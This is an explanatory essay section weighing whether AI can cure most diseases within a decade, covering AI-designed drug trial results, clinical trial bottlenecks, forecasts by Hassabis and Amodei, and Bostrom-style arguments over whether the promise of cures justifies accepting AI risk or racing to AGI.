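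A few failures prove little, since most drugs fail. The best comparison with ordinary drugs comes from Jayatunga and colleagues, who reviewed the pipelines of more than 100 AI-focused biotech companies. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports that, of the drugs with results, 21 of 24 had succeeded in Phase 1 and 4 of 10 in Phase 2. The Phase 1 rate, about 87%, is well above the FDA's figure of 70%. The Phase 2 rate of 40% is about normal.

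*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a sensible explanation. AI seems to be good at designing molecules that are safe and behave well in the body, which is enough for Phase 1, but success in Phase 2 depends more on the biology of the target. The chemist Andreas Bender and his colleagues are more sceptical about even the Phase 1 result, because most AI programmes have worked on familiar targets and familiar kinds of molecule, where safety problems are less likely.

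The Phase 2 figure is also too uncertain to support a firm conclusion. Even if AI had doubled the success rate to 66%, a sample of ten drugs would still have four or fewer successes about one time in twelve. Companies also designed the drugs in the sample before AlphaFold 3 or IsoDDE existed. If both rates are accurate and the FDA's Phase 3 rate stays the same, about one AI-designed drug in ten would get through all three phases. That is better than one in 15, but nowhere near enough to end disease by 2035.

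### The drug developers' objection

Derek Lowe, a medicinal chemist who blogs about drug discovery for the journal Science, was among those who objected to Hassabis's 60 Minutes remarks. Lowe can be scathing about such predictions. An experienced chemist's scorn is a reason to examine a forecast closely, but it doesn't show that it is wrong.

His underlying argument is much more useful. He has said for years that drugs fail mainly in human trials, because the target was wrong or the drug does unforeseen harm, and by then companies have spent most of the money and time. A program that finds molecules faster may just deliver more candidates to the same bottleneck.

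The record so far mostly supports Lowe. AI-designed drugs have done best in the trial phase that depends on the molecule, but no better than usual in the phase that depends on the biology. Zasocitinib is a partial exception, because its designers improved results for patients without discovering any new biology. Today's drugs may be mediocre for many other known targets, and AI could do a lot of good there within the decade.

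### Amodei's compressed century

The strongest reply to Lowe comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* argues that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He was thinking of AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and running as millions of copies at once.

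Amodei accepts that current tools do not solve the main problem, but he expects future AI to do the whole job of a biologist, including choosing questions, planning experiments and inventing new ways to measure things. He thinks a small number of discoveries drive most progress in biology, and that researchers could have made many of them much earlier. Biologists first noticed the DNA repeats now known as CRISPR in the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to turn them into a gene-editing tool. Millions of AI scientists looking for such opportunities in parallel might find them ten times as fast. They would then understand diseases better and choose better targets, which is what Lowe says is missing.

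He also argued that trials are slow largely because so many drugs barely work. This is right, because the number of patients needed to detect a benefit falls with the square of the benefit's size. A drug that works twice as well needs only a quarter as many patients. For a drug with an effect as large as zasocitinib's, roughly two dozen patients would usually be enough to show that it beats a placebo.

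Yet Takeda tested zasocitinib on nearly 3,000 people, partly to check its safety. If a drug causes serious harm in one patient in 1,000, researchers have to treat about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. That number is the same however well the drug works. Regulators often accept more uncertainty about rare harms when a disease is deadly, but they would be less willing to do so for a preventive pill that millions of healthy people might take.

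Amodei's favourite precedent is the Covid-19 vaccines, which went from a published virus genome to emergency authorisation in under a year. Pfizer gave its vaccine or a placebo to more than 40,000 volunteers. Within about four months, 170 of them had caught Covid, of whom only eight had received the vaccine. Governments had paid for factories in advance, and companies ran stages of testing at the same time. AI could help repeat much of this by finding suitable patients, preparing documents for regulators and analysing results as they arrive.

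But the trial was quick mainly because Covid was spreading quickly. For a slow disease, researchers have to wait much longer for enough people in the placebo group to get worse. A drug meant to prevent Alzheimer's in healthy 60-year-olds might need a trial of ten years or more, even if it works very well and AI helped to design it. Recruiting more people would shorten the wait somewhat, but very few of them would develop dementia in the first few years.

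Researchers can sometimes avoid the wait by measuring an early sign of the disease. Trials of HIV drugs measure the amount of virus in the blood, which changes within weeks and reliably predicts who will fall ill. Amodei hopes that AI will find more such markers. Researchers would still have to show that each one predicts what happens to patients, because a drug can improve a marker without helping them, as verubecestat did when it lowered amyloid. For slow diseases, checking a new marker could take years, unless researchers can test it using old blood samples and medical records.

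Amodei allowed for delays like these, which is why he predicted a tenfold acceleration rather than a hundredfold one. His forecast is also more modest than Hassabis's. He expected AI to defeat nearly all infections and most cancers, but thought that existing damage from Alzheimer's might be very hard to reverse.

His 5 to 10 years also begin only when such powerful AI exists, which he thought could be as early as 2026. If it comes in 2030, when Hassabis expects AGI, the compressed century would end between 2035 and 2040. Even a drug that AI discovered in the first few months would need about a year of preclinical work, leaving roughly four years for trials and review before 2035. That could be enough time to test a very effective psoriasis pill or a vaccine against a common infection, but not to find out whether a drug given at 60 prevents dementia at 75.

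## How the promise of cures is used in arguments about AI risk

If AI could end most disease, any delay in building it would mean more deaths. Some people conclude that society should accept serious risks for the cures, even some chance that AI kills everyone. Hassabis also promises cures, but he would have preferred to build AGI more slowly.

### The argument for speed

The argument has three steps:

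1. Disease and ageing kill tens of millions of people every year.
2. Advanced AI would prevent many of those deaths.
3. Each year of delay therefore costs many lives.

According to The Argument, an American online magazine, some AI executives defend their work by saying that its potential benefits, above all scientific and medical advances, justify the risks.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) makes the case in much more detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. His 2014 book on superintelligence, or AI far more capable than any human, did a lot to make people worry about AI. He now notes that 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that everyone also dies if nobody builds it. He compares humanity to a patient with severe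 heart disease who is deciding whether to have a dangerous operation.

In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left to live. A successful superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everybody at once, people can expect to live longer whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%. That figure depends on curing ageing as well as disease. If medicine added only 20 years to the average life, the risk would have to be below about 33%.

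That model compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom then asks how long to wait if safety research gradually lowers the risk. The best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the risk starts very high and falls slowly. In many of his scenarios, developers should reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it, because they can make it safe much faster once they have the real system to study.

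These models probably overstate the harm of short delays. They assume a constant death rate of one in 40 a year, which would mean about 205 million deaths annually in a world of 8.2 billion people. The true number is less than a third of that. The assumption is more accurate over several decades, as today's young people grow old. Bostrom's basic model also assumes that death rates fall as soon as superintelligence arrives, although he accepts that clinical trials would delay medical advances from slightly weaker AI.

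*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* reaches the milder conclusion that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. It also finds that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher risk. Bostrom agrees that interests differ, since the old and the ill gain most from an early launch and the young and healthy lose less by waiting. His comparison with surgery is weak because a patient consents to an operation, whereas a few companies would be taking this risk for everyone. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, writes in *Full speed ahead* that the race to superintelligence affects his chances of reaching 65. He calls arguments for accelerating it "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

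### What a year's delay would cost

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 60 million people die each year and that advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths. A year's delay would then result in 30 million deaths that AI could have prevented. Because 30 million is about 0.37% of the world's 8.2 billion people, lowering the risk of extinction by 0.37 percentage points would save as many lives on average. Counting only lives, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than that, for example from 10% to 9.6%.

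If AI would prevent only 5% of deaths, delaying it by a year would result in 3 million more deaths. The delay would be justified if it reduced the risk of AI killing everyone by 0.037 percentage points.

How quickly cures reach patients affects these figures. If new medicines take many years to pass trials and reach patients, AI will prevent few deaths at first, and delaying AGI will do most of its harm later. By then, other research might have found some of the same cures. Scientists could also keep collecting data and running trials during the delay, in which case a year without AGI would set medicine back by less than a year.

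The value of a year's delay also depends on how people use the time. If safety researchers cut the risk of extinction by a full percentage point, they would save 82 million lives on average, nearly three times the 30 million lost because of the delay. If they learned nothing, those deaths would bring no benefit. A delay could even raise the risk if careful developers stopped and reckless ones carried on. The calculation can't settle the argument, because nobody can measure the risk of extinction to within a few percentage points, let alone a few tenths of one. But it does show that a delay would need to reduce the risk only slightly to save more lives than it lost.

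Counting years of life changes the answer again, because most people who die of disease are old, while extinction would kill children too. If each person saved from disease gained ten years and each victim of extinction lost 40, the figure of 0.37 would fall to about 0.09. But if AI also cured ageing, everyone still alive then could expect to live for centuries, and the figure would return to about 0.37.

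Counting future people could matter even more. If extinction also prevented the births of 100 billion people, the first example would break even at 0.028 percentage points. Bostrom deliberately considers only people alive today. He notes that his earlier work counted future people and found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* disputes that step. It argues that if AI systems replaced humanity, they could still spread intelligent life across the universe, so the outcome would be an absolute disaster for the eight billion people alive now, but the long-term future would not be lost. This reply works only for someone who thinks a future of AI systems would be about as valuable as one with people in it. Anyone who doubts that has a strong reason to prefer delay.

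### Hassabis's slower plan

Hassabis accepts the first two steps of the argument for speed, but he doesn't conclude that the world should hurry. In 2023 he signed a one-sentence public statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. In the 60 Minutes interview where he made his remark about disease, he also said he worried that people would use AI to do harm and that humans might lose control of more autonomous systems.

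At Stanford in May 2026, Hassabis described the race between AI companies as a prisoners' dilemma. A company that takes longer to make its system safe falls behind one that doesn't, so each has a reason to cut corners even though none wants a catastrophe. He called for some form of government involvement, with rules that can change as quickly as the technology. Others in the industry have since made similar appeals. In September, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that racing ahead regardless of the consequences "seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously.

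Hassabis also told the Stanford audience that, with a magic wand, he would have built AGI in a research centre "perhaps like a CERN", the multinational physics laboratory near Geneva. Scientists there would have criticised one another's ideas and tried to understand each step before taking the next. In McDowell's transcript, he accepts that AGI would then have arrived "maybe 10 years later". He said chatbots ended that hope because language models worked better than he expected and became a valuable commercial product.

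Under the first set of illustrative numbers, another ten years of waiting would mean 300 million lives lost, equivalent to a risk of 3.7 percentage points. But Hassabis did not think the public would have had to wait for the benefits. Some researchers at the CERN-like project he imagined would have used parts of the work to build specialised systems, "like more AlphaFolds, curing diseases", while others worked carefully towards AGI.

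Hassabis's slower plan for developing AGI is hard to reconcile with his forecasts, which relied on AGI for the best medical outcomes. If specialised tools can cure most diseases, the promise of cures is no reason to hurry towards AGI. If they can't, his plan would have made many patients wait longer for cures.

### Whether cures require AGI

Demsas (2026) shows in *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?* that AI leaders mean different things when they talk about curing cancer. Hassabis means tools like AlphaFold that help scientists discover drugs. Greg Brockman of OpenAI told the story of a man arranging a personalised cancer vaccine for his dog. ChatGPT helped the man find the right people and techniques, but it did not make the vaccine. Amodei means AI that builds better AI until it can solve almost anything. Only Amodei's version depends on the kind of AI that worries people like Yudkowsky.

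Demsas became cautiously optimistic while reporting on AI in science, partly because AI is good at spotting patterns and could help doctors find cancers earlier. In the United States, nearly everyone with breast cancer that has not spread survives for at least five years, compared with about a third of those whose cancer has spread to distant organs or tissues. MASAI, a large screening trial, found that AI support contributed to a 12% fall in cancers that appeared between scheduled screenings. The survival figures exaggerate the benefit of early detection, because the five years are counted from an earlier date when a tumour is found sooner, and some small tumours would never have caused harm. Still, earlier detection is a medical benefit of AI that doesn't require anything like AGI.

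Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, makes a similar case, although she has much to gain from faster progress. She carries a mutation that gives her a very high risk of cancer. In June 2026, a few weeks after surgeons removed her ovaries at age 35, she published *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* in The Atlantic. One in four carriers of her mutation get breast cancer by age 40, and her mother had it at 45. Amodei mentored her when she was a student, and they shared the dream of using AI to detect cancer.

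Pierson expects AI to help with cancer but would not bet her life on a cure arriving soon. AI has done best in fields such as chess, where it can generate endless data and experiment freely. Data on cancer come from slow experiments and trials, and nobody can experiment freely on patients. She also thinks scientists and doctors have yet to make full use of the AI they already have. She writes that she would welcome more powerful AI if a cure for cancer were its only result, but she worries about its other effects. According to AI Brief's summary, *AI professor argues cancer promise does not justify rushing frontier AI* (2026), she concludes that she would wait longer for medical advances if that gave society more time to deal with AI's effects on jobs, inequality, surveillance and war.

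Her choice deserves respect because she would bear some of the consequences herself, but other patients, such as someone already dying of cancer, could reasonably choose differently. Her best example is Anthropic's release of its Fable 5 model. The company feared people would use the model to develop biological weapons, so it temporarily stopped it from answering most basic biology questions. This made Fable 5 less useful for cancer research than older, weaker models. Knowledge that helps design medicines can also help design weapons, so greater general ability does not automatically mean greater medical benefit.

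A reader commenting on Planned Obsolescence's *The costs of caution* argues that society doesn't have to choose between going all in on AGI and stopping AI development altogether, because it could cure cancer without AGI.

The strongest reply is that specialised tools may not fill the gaps in biological knowledge. AlphaFold solved a problem that scientists had already identified, while a more general AI might connect findings from distant fields and find new problems to study.

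There is some early evidence for this. In autumn 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI agents had found a new kind of repeating pattern in DNA, similar to CRISPR. The agents predicted that one of the proteins beside these repeats was a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Critics complained that Anthropic had done no laboratory work. According to Omics! Omics!'s *Anyone, Anywhere Can Be An Experimental Biochemist* (2026), the biotech company Ginkgo then made several of the predicted enzymes and showed that they worked, in an experiment that cost $14,000 at list prices. The blog's author works at Ginkgo, which sells this service, but the test is still a good check on the AI's prediction.

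The discovery suggests that general models can find new biology, which weakens the case for relying only on specialised tools. It doesn't show that cures need AGI, since the agents ran on a general model that falls well short of it. The discovery also isn't a treatment, and another protein beside the repeats is still not understood.

The same biologist is sceptical that AI will cure most major diseases within ten years. *Pharmacology is Hard* (Omics! Omics!, 2026) describes a lymphoma drug that works only after the body has chemically changed it twice. The drug suits only patients with certain genes and is unsafe for some of those patients, and how it works is still not entirely clear. A program that predicts binding would miss most of this. A cleverer AI might work out more of it, but it would still need evidence from patients.

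The journalist Kelsey Piper, who debated the question with Demsas, doubts that today's general-purpose AI is suited to curing cancer. She argues that language models are good at tasks where somebody can check the answer, but that much of the work of curing cancer is not like that. If she is right, building larger language models faster would save few cancer patients.

The number of lives lost by waiting for AGI therefore depends heavily on how much AGI adds to specialised tools. If specialised AI would arrive anyway, and AGI would prevent a further 5% of deaths, the ten-year delay in Hassabis's plan would lead to 30 million preventable deaths instead of 300 million. Bostrom allows for this in his own argument. If people became confident that medicine would slow age-related decline by 90% within five years, he writes, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, because most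 people alive today could expect to live to see it. He thinks such a breakthrough is more plausible if AGI is still several decades away.

### Promises and public trust

Amodei, who has made the promise himself, wrote in a post on X in August 2026 that saying AI will cure cancer had become "more a cliche than it is inspiring" and that most people think it is deceptive (quoted in Willison, 2026). He blamed a long-standing distrust of companies and governments, and said the most accurate criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered on their big promises.

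Hassabis had said much the same at Stanford three months earlier. He said the field should stop talking "in the hypothetical about curing cancer and actually cure cancer", and that there should be 20 AlphaFolds by now. He also thought some of his peers sounded far too certain about the future.

Ma (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* that Amodei wrote of "early glimmers" of great results in biology and said he would avoid empty promises until he had something to show. Less than six weeks later, he predicted that AI could help cure most diseases within five to ten years, according to Mion's *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (2026). By then he could point to the CRISPR-like discovery, but a pattern in DNA is far from a cure, and people who already thought the promise deceptive had little reason to change their minds.

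Jeffrey Reid's essay *Only a Constellation of Stars* (2026), published in his newsletter Tears in Rain, places Hassabis in a 55-year line of respected people and institutions that promised to cure everything. He argues that none has delivered, though most made real, if mundane, progress. The line begins in 1971, when President Richard Nixon launched a "war on cancer" and Congress began to spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on research. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan promised to help "cure, prevent, or manage all diseases by the end of the century", in the words of Biohub's *Announcing our science initiative*. They gave themselves 84 years and counted managing a disease as success, while Hassabis spoke of curing disease in about ten years.

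Past failures are a good reason to doubt new promises of cures, but they don't prove that the next one will fail, because earlier researchers had much weaker tools. Such promises can also do harm by drawing attention away from prevention. Longreads (2025) summarises an essay that Sofi Thanhauser wrote while she was a cancer patient. She compares the promise of a cure to a ritual and argues that the war on cancer did little to keep people away from the chemicals that cause it.

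Reid co-founded the Regeneron Genetics Center, which has sequenced the genes of nearly three million people to look for drug targets. It has given its parent company, Regeneron, more than 40 new targets and drug programmes. One of its findings inspired a drug for inherited high cholesterol that the FDA approved in 2021. Yet at its launch the centre promised only to help define disease targets and improve drug development. Reid prefers goals like these because outsiders can check whether an organisation has met them.

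### The charge of self-interest

Reid says Isomorphic raised $2.1 billion partly by promising to solve all disease. He thinks most people in the field honestly want to help but have incentives to make grand claims, and he doesn't accuse Hassabis of dishonesty. Hassabis himself suspects that "raising money" is a motive for some of what his peers say about AI.

Critics can point to the timing of Hassabis's own claim. On 1 April 2025, less than three weeks before the 60 Minutes broadcast, GZERO Media (2025) reported Isomorphic's first $600 million round together with his vow to "solve all disease with the help of AI". The broadcast came too late to help with that round, but it may have helped with the next two. Investors also had other reasons to invest, including AlphaFold's success and Alphabet's support.

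Hassabis's ambition is much older than Isomorphic. He recalls telling investors in 2010 that DeepMind's plan was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else, by which he says he mainly meant science and medicine. This is limited evidence of pure motives, because it is his own recollection and he was trying to raise money at the time. But the pitch mostly confused the investors, so he is unlikely to have chosen it because it was easy to sell.

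His record with AlphaFold is better evidence. He became interested in protein folding as a student in the 1990s, and his team started work on it in 2016, five years before Isomorphic was founded. DeepMind then gave away AlphaFold's predictions, although he thought they could have been worth billions of dollars. Isomorphic has shared IsoDDE less freely.

Hassabis also became vaguer about the date as the sums being raised grew. If he had been using the ten-year forecast mainly to attract investors, he would have had a strong reason to repeat it during the much larger funding rounds of 2026.
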